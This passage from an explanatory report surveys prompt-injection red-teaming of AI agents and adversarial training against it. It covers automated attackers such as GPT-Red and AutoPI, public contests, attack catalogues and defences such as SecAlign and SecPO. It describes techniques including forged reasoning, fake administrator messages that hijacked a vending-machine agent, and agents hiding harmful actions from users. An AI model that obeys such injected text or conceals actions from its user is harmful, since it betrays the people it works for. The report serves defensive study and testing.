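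4. The software checks that the attack and the environment are valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The software inserts the attack in the chosen place, and the defender resumes its task from there.
6. The software scores both sides. It checks whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The scores in step 6 need not mirror each other, because a defender that resists the attack can still fail the user's task.

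In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues tracked how the attacker and defender affected each other. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a strategy that worked, then fell as the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another strategy. Simple attempts to override the system message appeared early in training, while forged reasoning, a more complex attack, appeared later. Later versions of the attacker outperformed earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker kept its old skills as it learned new ones.

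Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did better against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to reuse one strategy, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. For the full run, OpenAI used a varied group of defenders, partly to discourage such repetition.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. Starting with such a capable attacker and including older, weaker defenders probably let OpenAI avoid the problem that Yin and colleagues had with their small model. OpenAI also mixed in ordinary training tasks to keep GPT-Red honest and good at following instructions.

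The run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest documented safety training run, but give no figure for its computing power or cost. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use because a model this good at attacking agents would also be useful to criminals.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

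OpenAI's best-known test of GPT-Red uses scenarios from a public prompt injection competition held in late 2025. Human contestants attacked AI agents in a range of settings, with goals that differed from those GPT-Red trained on. OpenAI built an internal copy of the competition, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write its own against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

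Training explains only part of the gap. GPT-Red could also try its attacks on the defender through a testing tool, which can return more information than contestants get in a competition. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5, GPT-Red's starting model, in the same scenarios. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without testing it, its average success rate was about the same as the humans', but it did much better with the tool. GPT-Red did better still, even when both models made the same number of tool calls, and it also tended to use the tool more.

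The comparison with GPT-5.5 is better evidence of what training achieved, because both models had the same tool. The comparison with humans shows how much more a company can learn from a trained attacker with privileged access than from a competition. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues warn that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything. The scenarios were fixed in advance, and humans may think of situations or whole types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

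A second test involved ten data-theft tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training. The target was Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker could choose which task to try next and apply what it had learned from the others. OpenAI ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 three times each with the same tools. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. GPT-Red also used fewer tokens to get its results. Ten tasks and three runs are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the results suggest that training helps most on tasks that are too hard for prompting alone.

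The third test used a real product, an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. Its agent talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a closely matching simulation, then told it to get the agent to do three things: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

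After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three goals against the real machine by adding false information that made its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities and was testing new safeguards when it published the results. An attack developed in simulation can therefore work on a live system, at least when the simulation is a close copy. An outsider would have to build that copy or practise on the real machine, where somebody might notice the failed attempts.

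Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red trained less on images, jailbreaks, and attacks that take several turns of conversation. The results above come mainly from prompt injection, so they are little evidence of how well it would do in a long conversation with a model that is refusing to help with a weapon.

Some outside evidence also suggests that GPT-Red doesn't find every attack. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, yet the four-billion-parameter attacker built by Yin and colleagues at a university later succeeded in 45.0% of cases against GPT-5.6 Terra. They used a different benchmark and allowed ten attempts per case, so the figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's own.

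### When a small team should search

Few organisations can afford anything like GPT-Red. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) offers the best evidence on what a smaller team should do, because it compares search with trained attackers at equal cost.

AutoPI searches for injections using a catalogue of 34 techniques, divided into 132 more specific forms. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection of each form, then rewrites the failures using comments from a judge. AutoPI can also skip the catalogue and keep revising a single attack that is already strong. Damianakis and Psounis compared both versions with the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* and with PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies before it attacks. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on 949 *AgentDojo* scenarios.

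| Attacker | Prepared in advance | Scenarios broken at equal cost | Techniques that worked, out of 34 | GPU-seconds per attempt, including preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' attacker | Yes | 84.1% | 21 | At least 4.7 |
| AutoPI, revising one strong attack | No | 68.2% | 20 | 0.6 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 57.3% | 22 | 14.5 |
| AutoPI, using the catalogue | No | 42.9% | 31 | 0.6 |

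The attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke the most scenarios, even when Damianakis and Psounis included an estimated 78 GPU-hours of training in its compute total. That estimate is a lower bound, because the released version trained against paid commercial models and its developers didn't report what that cost. The technique counts come from longer runs that gave the rival attackers more attempts, so the counts don't understate what those attackers could do.

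The differences almost disappeared against a tougher target, Claude Haiku 5.5. The two versions of AutoPI each broke six of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and the reinforcement-learned attacker each broke five, and the fixed attack that comes with *AgentDojo* broke four. AutoPI led the next-best attackers by one scenario, which Damianakis and Psounis describe as a lead of at least 20%.

A small team that wants to know whether its own agent is vulnerable should usually start with search. Search needs no training, works on models available only through a public interface, and can begin on a new target within seconds. If the team already has an attack that sometimes works, revising it will probably find the most failures. If not, the catalogue is the safer choice. *AgentDojo*'s fixed attack broke none of the 41 scenarios in another benchmark, IPI Arena. Revising that attack broke 12 of them, and using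 the catalogue broke 14.

If search finds nothing, the team can try an existing trained attacker before building one. Damianakis and Psounis ran the released version of Yin and colleagues' attacker, and it broke 42.6% of the *AgentDojo* scenarios on its first attempt, compared with 10.4% for the fixed attack, although it had been trained on a different benchmark against other models.

Training an attacker is worthwhile when a team will attack many models over a long period, or when it needs thousands of new attacks to retrain its own model. Even then, the team could first try Google's cheaper method of using search to find a few successful injections and then prompting a model to adapt them. Damianakis and Psounis have released AutoPI's attacks for training defenders but haven't yet trained one on them, so nobody knows how much protection the wider range of techniques would provide.

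A team that relies on search should also run some searches limited to a single technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts, but it withstood an attacker limited to forged conversation turns in only 36%. The general attacker could also forge turns, but it used its attempts on other techniques. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google now rewards its automated red teamer for finding new ways to manipulate a model, and not for rewording old ones.

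## Human testers, bounties and the catalogue of known attacks

The operators of an automated attacker choose where it searches and what its goal is. Other people often make different choices, so AI companies also collect attacks from their own staff, outside researchers, public contests and material published by strangers. Many of these attacks duplicate each other and some work only occasionally, so a company has to sort them into one list before its engineers can use them.

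### Staff, bounties and published attacks

Google's human red team works from realistic user profiles, and its testers help product teams fix the problems they find. At Anthropic, an internal team continuously probes the company's browser agent. The main limit on human testing is labour. OpenAI says that human exercises take a long time to design and run, and that the attacks they produce are too few and too similar to train a model on.

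Companies also pay outsiders to report attacks. According to Gavish, Google's AI Vulnerability Rewards Program pays researchers who find new injection attacks, and Google invites some of them to live hacking events where they attack unreleased features. Google's staff also watch blogs, social media and press releases for published attacks, then try each one on Google's products.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a one-week bounty that the company ran before it released Claude Sonnet 5. Expert testers competed for prizes in 11 new scenarios without knowing which models they were attacking. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario per model, so they had no reason to submit the same attack in many different wordings. Anthropic switched off the extra protections it builds into its products, so the bounty tested the model alone.

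Governments also test models. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI describes the work as ongoing and not tied to any one launch.

### The 2025 prompt injection contest

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run public contests since 2024. The first drew 631 participants, who attacked 25 models for $40,000 in prizes. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents. Croft counts 62,000 breaches in *Agent Red-Teaming*.

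A smaller contest in late 2025 produced more useful evidence on indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. OpenAI later copied the contest to test GPT-Red.

The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each, the agent had already started an ordinary task, and the contestant filled one gap in the material the agent was reading. The harmful action usually resembled the agent's real work. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it.

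Contestants got credit only if the agent also hid what it had done. In most scenarios, ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored its final reply for signs of the attack.

Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models look less secure when the results are counted by scenario. Contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios included in the results and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them, or more than a third. The results exclude four other scenarios, which belonged to a trial round.

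Tool-calling agents were the easiest to hijack, at 4.82% of attempts, followed by computer-use agents at 3.13% and coding agents at 2.51%. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that their coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training data. More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on a hard science test was −0.31, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

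Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also asked vendors to switch off protective filters and ran most of the models without step-by-step reasoning. However, contestants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate, so they hadn't run out when the contest closed.

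### Attacks that transfer

Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two others. This shows whether an attack found on one model is worth testing on another. Opus 4.5 fell to 2.5% of them and Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, to 53%. Much depended on where an attack came from:

| Model the attack first broke | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
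|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues think the attacks that beat robust models exploit something basic in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but the set included only 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5. Contestants could also have refined their attacks on easier models before trying them on Opus, which would also explain why those attacks transferred well.

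A company with a robust model should therefore expect little benefit from a large collection of attacks on another company's weak model, but it should immediately test any attack that broke a competitor's robust model.

A list of attacks also puts the models they were written against at a disadvantage. Gray Swan's follow-up contest had 28 scenarios, and the organisers kept 1,130 attacks after removing duplicates and selecting those that transferred well. When Anthropic used them to compare models, it warned that the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro weren't directly comparable with the rest, because contestants had written attacks against those two.

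### Gray Swan's 2026 relaunch

In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest site with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection, its largest prize pool so far. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as the sponsors. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November.

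The agents run in simulated environments, which Gray Swan and outside testers first try to break out of. A person has to operate each agent being tested, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The public site offers only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted testers who sign nondisclosure agreements sometimes test models without safeguards.

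Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The best performer on the original site was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading chatbots to break their rules. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the tester may have to set up the environment and plant content where the agent will find it. The relaunched site therefore includes beginners' challenges and training certificates, and any company that relies on contests would benefit if these produce more skilled testers.

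People can still break the newest models. In a Gray Swan challenge that ended on 27 November 2026, the hardest of 24 models to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, which contestants broke in 0.3% of attempts, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. They broke the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%.

Contestants tend to submit what the prize rules reward. One of Gray Swan's 2025 contests set aside $10,000 for finding over-refusals and required each person's entries to be meaningfully distinct. A company that pays only for hijacks will hear much less about how its defences harm ordinary users.

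### Whether people or machines find better attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attack vectors", though it gave no figures. The automated attacker described in the same announcement tried and combined techniques already known to work, so it wasn't designed to invent new ones. OpenAI had earlier complained that automated red teaming often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that failed.

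The strongest contrary evidence came eight months later, when OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. Dylan Hunn, who helped create GPT-Red, called it "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

OpenAI's 13% figure for human testers is lower than the contest results suggest. Dziemian and colleagues report that every model failed in at least 35.1% of scenarios, the share for Opus 4.5, so contestants as a group must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least that share of the scenarios it faced. The 13% probably describes a typical attempt or tester, or depends on some difference in OpenAI's copy of the contest. GPT-5.1 also joined only in the contest's second main wave, so people had less time to work on it. GPT-Red may well still be better than all the contestants combined, but comparing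 its 84% with 13% overstates the margin.

The two companies' claims also concern different skills. OpenAI measured how often an attacker could write a working injection when somebody else had chosen the entry point and the goal. Anthropic's statement is about discovering new kinds of attack, which may include noticing an entry point that nobody had thought to test. OpenAI has some evidence on discovery, since its Atlas attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed. But it didn't say how many human discoveries the attacker missed, so the evidence doesn't show which is better at discovery.

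A study by Stanford and Gray Swan, listed in Gray Swan's *Latest News*, found that specialised AI agents could outperform most human professionals at penetration testing (breaking into computer networks with the owner's permission). This makes it less plausible that humans are better at security in general, but the study didn't test prompt injection.

The evidence now favours automated attackers over human testers when the scenario is fixed and the model can be queried many times. Nobody has shown whether humans or machines are better at deciding what to attack. A fairer test would give both sides a whole product without specifying an entry point, then count the distinct techniques that each found and the other missed. Anthropic was still using human testers in 2026, when it ran its expert bounty, and OpenAI says it will keep human and third-party testing alongside GPT-Red.

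### Google's catalogue

Google puts attacks from all these sources into one vulnerability catalogue, where its staff reproduce, deduplicate, label and assign each one before generating variants of it.

Suppose an outside researcher reports that a stranger's calendar invitation can make an office assistant share a private document. The finding and its numbers are invented, but a finished record might look like this:

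| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Outside researcher, through the bounty programme |
| What happens | The assistant shares a private meeting document with an outside address |
| What the attacker needs | The user's email address, to send an invitation |
| What the user asked for | A briefing on tomorrow's meetings |
| Reproduction | 6 successes in 40 runs (15%), with the model version and settings noted |
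| Duplicate check | Same technique as an earlier email attack, but a new entry point; linked, not closed |
| Technique | Text that imitates an instruction from the user |
| Impact | Security: theft of private data |
| Owners | Calendar team for the interim fix, model training team for the lasting one |
| Variants | 500 written and 320 kept after checks: 260 for training, 60 for testing |

The first four entries show whether the attack is realistic. This attack needs no access to the user's account, and the user has made an ordinary request.

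Technique and impact need separate labels because different teams use them. The training team needs to know that the model mistook an outsider's text for the user's, while the calendar team needs to know that the assistant can share a document without asking. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, broadly divides impacts into security impacts, such as data theft and denial of service, and safety impacts, such as illegal or harmful content. The team also looks for failures that ordinary users run into by accident, which a catalogue built only around attackers would leave out.

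A report contains one example of an attack, and a model trained on it could learn to resist only that wording. Google therefore uses a tool called Simula to generate variants. In the calendar example, these might change the language, the supposed sender or the document requested, or put the text in a shared file instead of an invitation. Staff should test the variants before using them, because a rewritten attack may no longer work or may ask for something the assistant can't do.

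Gavish reports that this workflow has increased Google's synthetic data generation by 75%. That figure measures output, not how varied the attacks are or how many of them work.

Google keeps its training and validation examples separate, but how a company divides them also matters. If it splits 320 variants at random, nearly identical attacks will end up in both sets, and the model will score well on examples that closely resemble its training data. In the calendar example, the company could instead make all 60 test variants arrive through shared files and keep such variants out of the training set. A good score would then show that the model had learned to resist more than attacks in calendar invitations.

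### Duplicates

Exact copies of an attack are easy to remove. Dziemian and colleagues computed an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each attack and deleted those with matching hashes for the same model and scenario. But changing a single character changes the hash, so this method misses reworded copies.

To find those, they converted each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning and linked attacks whose lists were very similar. The largest group contained 63 near-identical attacks, all from one person. Together, these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They used the same template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. A catalogue that counted them as 63 discoveries would greatly exaggerate what the company knew. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large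 collection of successful attacks can hide this kind of repetition.

Merging too much causes the opposite problem. If the company closed the calendar report because it already had a report of an email attack with similar wording, the calendar team might never hear about the calendar attack. The 63 attacks likewise share one technique but exposed failures in 21 scenarios. A catalogue can avoid both problems by grouping attacks under a technique and keeping a separate entry for each place the technique works.

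### Attacks that work only sometimes

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a real attack may fail when somebody checks it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. A company that tests each reported attack only once could therefore reject a large share of real ones.

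As with best-of-N sampling, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The calendar attack works 15% of the time, so three reruns would all fail 61% of the time, and the company would probably close the report. With 20 reruns, the chance of missing it falls to about 4%. Rarer attacks need far more. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the number of reruns must be at least:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

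This comes to 19 runs for an attack that works 15% of the time and 149 for one that works 2% of the time. Those runs are worth doing if the possible harm is serious, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people.

Reruns also have to match the original conditions. The company may have updated the model since the researcher wrote the report, or the researcher's account may have had different tools connected. Staff should ask for the full record of the run and note the model version and settings. If the attack still fails, they can check the probability the model gave to the harmful action. An attack that raises that probability from almost nothing to 1% belongs in the catalogue, even if nobody has reproduced it.

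### Reports closed as out of scope

Every bounty or contest needs rules about what counts as a successful attack, and those rules can exclude real hijacks. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those cases also passed the test on the agent's reply, so the reported attack success rate was 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% passed, so roughly three in four attacks that made it take the harmful action didn't count as successes.

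The rule made sense for a contest about concealed attacks, but a user whose agent sends money to a thief loses the money even if the agent mentions it afterwards. A company that imported only the winning entries would miss most of the cases in which Opus 4.5 obeyed an attacker.

Product defences can lead to the same mistake. If a filter blocks the calendar attack, a product team may close the report because no customer is at risk. The model would still obey a reworded version that got past the filter, so the training team needs the example anyway. The company can avoid losing it by deciding separately whether to pay for a report, whether to fix the product and whether to keep the attack in the catalogue.

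## Retraining the model on successful attacks

A catalogue of working attacks tells developers what a model must learn to resist, but there are several ways to teach it. Most of them go back to research on image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted classifiers that nobody could fool by making tiny changes to a picture. They wrote the goal as a formula:

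min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker adds a change δ from a set S of permitted changes. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is an average over all the images.

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the permitted change that does the most damage to the current model. In the outer part, the developer adjusts θ so that even this worst case does little damage. The two steps have to alternate because adjusting θ changes which attack is worst.

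This formula guarantees that nothing in S can fool the model if the maximum loss is small. Training on a list of known attacks offers no such guarantee about attacks missing from the list. But the formula's guarantee covers only S, which serves as the threat model, and it holds only if the search finds the worst attack.

Mądry and colleagues' search calculates how each pixel should change to raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and moves the image back into S if the step took it outside. They had good reason to trust this search, because when they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, it kept ending at very similar losses. A digit-reading model trained on the images the search found still got more than 89% of its answers right under the strongest attacks they tried. A model trained the same way on CIFAR10, a harder set of small colour photographs,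 got 46% right.

### Why text needs an approximation

A search for attacks in text has to swap whole tokens and test each result, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses the model's internals to choose promising swaps, takes more than 30 minutes per example. At that rate, a single pass through 19,000 training examples would take more than a year of continuous searching. The model would also change during that time, so the early attacks would be out of date.

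The set S is also a problem when the input is text. For images, S can contain every picture that looks the same as the original to a person. But a stranger can write an email of any length on any subject, so no search will cover every possible email.

Developers therefore replace the inner search with a method that needs less compute. They can write attacks from a template before training starts, find them with a short search against the current model, or have a trained attacker write them. Strictly, adversarial training means attacking the latest version of the model at every step. Shi and colleagues use the term loosely for any method that trains on adversarial data, and it covers all the methods below only in that loose sense.

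### Fine-tuning on clean answers

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model an input and the answer it should give. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) used it with template attacks, which take the least effort to produce. They added a stray instruction to the data in ordinary examples of a model following instructions. For instance, a user might ask for a recipe for the dish named in a document, and the document might contain the word "omelette" followed by a question about the history of yoga. The correct answer is an omelette recipe that ignores the question.

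StruQ also puts the instruction and the data in separate channels. Ordinary software marks where each begins and deletes any text in the data that imitates the markers. The model can then be trained on reliable markers, although it can still follow instructions that appear in the data.

On Llama, an open model from Meta, StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to below 2%. The success rate of TAP, the tree search described earlier, fell from 97% to 9%, while GCG's fell only from 97% to 58%. StruQ's training included neither attack, so some of the resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but not enough to stop GCG.

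Supervised fine-tuning is simple because it needs only inputs and good answers, with no grader or repeated attempts. However, it makes the right answer more likely without showing the model which answers are wrong. This hardly matters for a classifier with two labels, because raising the probability of one lowers that of the other. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, so training can make the right answer (the omelette recipe) more likely while barely affecting the wrong one (the answer about yoga).

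### Training a preference

SecAlign addresses this by showing the model both answers and training it to prefer the good one. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for fitting models to human preferences, with this loss:

−log σ( β log [π(good | x) / π₀(good | x)] − β log [π(bad | x) / π₀(bad | x)] )

The input x contains the injection. The model in training gives an answer probability π, and the original model gave it probability π₀. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how tightly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one, measured against the original model's probabilities.

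Preference training usually requires people to judge which answer is better, but SecAlign doesn't, because the bad answer is the dataset's existing answer to the injected question.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign on two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The best optimised attack succeeded against StruQ in 27% of cases on Mistral and 45% on Llama3, but against SecAlign in only 1% and 8%. The test was narrow, with 208 examples and an attacker who wanted the model to print one particular word.

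Agents turned out to be much harder. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied SecAlign to the larger Llama-3.3-70B, it nearly destroyed the model's ability to use tools. Their revised method, Meta-SecAlign, restored it:

| Llama-3.3-70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-style tasks (*AgentDojo*): benign utility | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
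| Utility under attack | 43.4% | 7.9% | 79.5% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Web browsing tasks (WASP): benign utility | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| ASR, counting only completed attacks | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |

SecAlign got a perfect score on *AgentDojo* because the model did almost nothing. In training, the injection always came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In an *AgentDojo* task, a system message full of instructions comes first and the user's request comes last, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty reply.

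Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the start of the data. In a comparison that kept the rest of the method the same, this change raised benign utility from 15.5% to 84.5%.

The source of the training answers also mattered. SecAlign used answers written by an old OpenAI model, while Meta-SecAlign uses the undefended model's own answers to clean inputs. Answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, worked less well. Benign utility on *AgentDojo* was only 57.7%, and ASR on a test of instruction following was 36.2%, compared with 4.0% for the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model partly learning to copy the other model's style when it trains on that model's answers.

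The rise above the undefended model's 59.8% is specific to this version of Llama, which often failed to produce a usable tool call before training. On Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, benign utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

Training a model to ignore instructions in data can also help it handle harmless text that contains them, such as a list of commands that the user wants reworded. The Meta-SecAlign model reworded such sentences correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model, which tended to carry out the commands instead.

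### Rewarding behaviour

With reinforcement learning, the developer needs a way to recognise a correct answer but doesn't have to write one. PIPETTE, for example, tests whether the agent finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. This suits agents, because a long task may have hundreds of acceptable solutions, and it lets a model train on its own reasoning. The drawbacks are that it requires running many attempts and that a bad grader can damage the model.

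A single score for a whole response is also a blunt signal. An agent may write a good summary and then send the user's password to a stranger, and the score doesn't tell it which part was wrong. *SecOPD* describes a way to score each token instead. The model in training answers an input that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model then sees the same input with the injection removed, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. The score for token t is:

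Aₜ = log(probability from the frozen copy) − log(probability from the model in training)

Suppose the injection leads the model to start a bank transfer, and the model gives the first token of that command a probability of 50%. The frozen copy, whose input doesn't mention a transfer, gives the token 0.1%. The score is ln(0.001 / 0.5) ≈ −6.2, so training strongly discourages that token. If both models give a token of the summary 50%, its score is zero and training neither encourages nor discourages it.

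The researchers compared the methods on Qwen3.6-27B, using the same 19,000 training examples. They then trained a separate attacker against each version with PISmith, the reinforcement-learning method mentioned earlier, and gave it ten attempts per case:

| Training method | ASR within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign (preferences) | 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, one score per response | 61.2% |
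| SecOPD, one score per token | 9.0% |

Meta-SecAlign's 94.0% is a warning about easy tests, since a simpler adaptive attack had succeeded against the same model only 5.5% of the time.

The 61.2% figure is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general. In that run, a judge rewarded the model only for not following the injection, and the injections came from simple templates. AI companies train on far more varied attacks and can also reward the model for finishing the task. Attacks can also succeed against SecOPD, as the earlier comparison with PIPETTE showed.

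### Training on stronger attacks

Better scoring can make up for weak attacks only up to a point. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) improved both the scoring and the attacks in the same model. It returned to preference training and identified a flaw in SecAlign's loss, which keeps the model close to the original model's behaviour on the attacked input. The original model follows the attacker's instructions on that input, so staying close to it leaves the new model vulnerable. SecPO instead compares the new model with the original's behaviour on the clean input. This small code change makes training concentrate on the examples where the injection had the most effect.

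To find stronger attacks, Chen and colleagues have a language model write injections and revise them based on how a judge scores the results. For each training example, they keep the best of 240 attempts. They run the searches for a batch of examples at once to save time.

Training on these attacks reduced the attack success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign, depending on which of three adaptive attacks was used. The new loss reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. On *AgentDojo*, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The model's scores on nine tests of ordinary ability did not noticeably decline.

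An attacker that keeps learning can also produce stronger attacks. Wallace and colleagues compared three ways of training a small GPT-5-series defender on the IH-Challenge tasks, which test whether a model puts the developer's instructions above the user's. In the first, a frozen language model wrote the attacks from a prompt. In the second, the frozen model could also try out its attacks on the defender and revise them. In the third, the attacker and defender trained together. On separate tests of direct prompt injection, the defender trained together with its attacker improved fastest and became the most robust.

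A likely reason is that once the defender resists every attack from a frozen attacker, it has nothing more to learn from reinforcement learning, whereas a live attacker switches to different attacks.

The experiment didn't test an attacker that was trained first and then frozen. Both of its frozen attackers were models prompted to attack but not trained to. OpenAI used a trained, frozen attacker for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had learned by playing against other defenders and had finished training before it wrote attacks for the new model. The experiment is good evidence for training the attacker, but it doesn't show how much GPT-5.6 would have gained from facing one that was still learning.

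### Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind used this kind of training on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues created realistic conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information. They expanded the attacks from their automated searches into many thousands of variants, inserted them into the conversations, and kept the ones that worked.

Google then needed a good answer to each attack. It added a warning to the prompt, telling the model not to reveal private information, and had the model try again. A classifier that could see the user's request and the model's response, but not the hostile text, checked whether the response made sense as an answer to the user. Google kept only responses that ignored the attack and did the user's task. Like Meta-SecAlign, this method keeps the training answers close to the model's own style. Google used these answers for supervised fine-tuning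 and added reinforcement learning, which doesn't need prepared answers.

For the tests reported in the paper, the training data included attacks through email but none through the calendar. Each attack tried to steal a passport number, and the searches could adapt to the new model:

| Search method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
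| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues give the average reduction as about 47%, meaning 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. The training worked very well against beam search's random tokens and less well against attacks in ordinary language. TAP lost almost none of its effectiveness when applied to the calendar.

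Google also replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, in 1,799 prompts involving five tools absent from the training data. Their success rate dropped from 92% to 18%, so without the adaptive tests, Google would have reached a much more favorable conclusion about the retraining.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater ability to follow instructions made it easier to attack in plain language. If so, the table understates the effect of the training. The evidence that the training did no harm is also indirect. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots, level with other leading models, but there was no version without the training to compare it with.

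Shi and colleagues also tried adding the warning to the finished model's prompt. In the calendar test, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.5 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. Against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, it succeeded 10.8% of the time. The warning, only a few sentences long, did far more than the retraining. But it suits this test unusually well because the attacker always wanted private information, whereas a real user may want the assistant to share a passport number with a travel agent.

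### Claude in the browser

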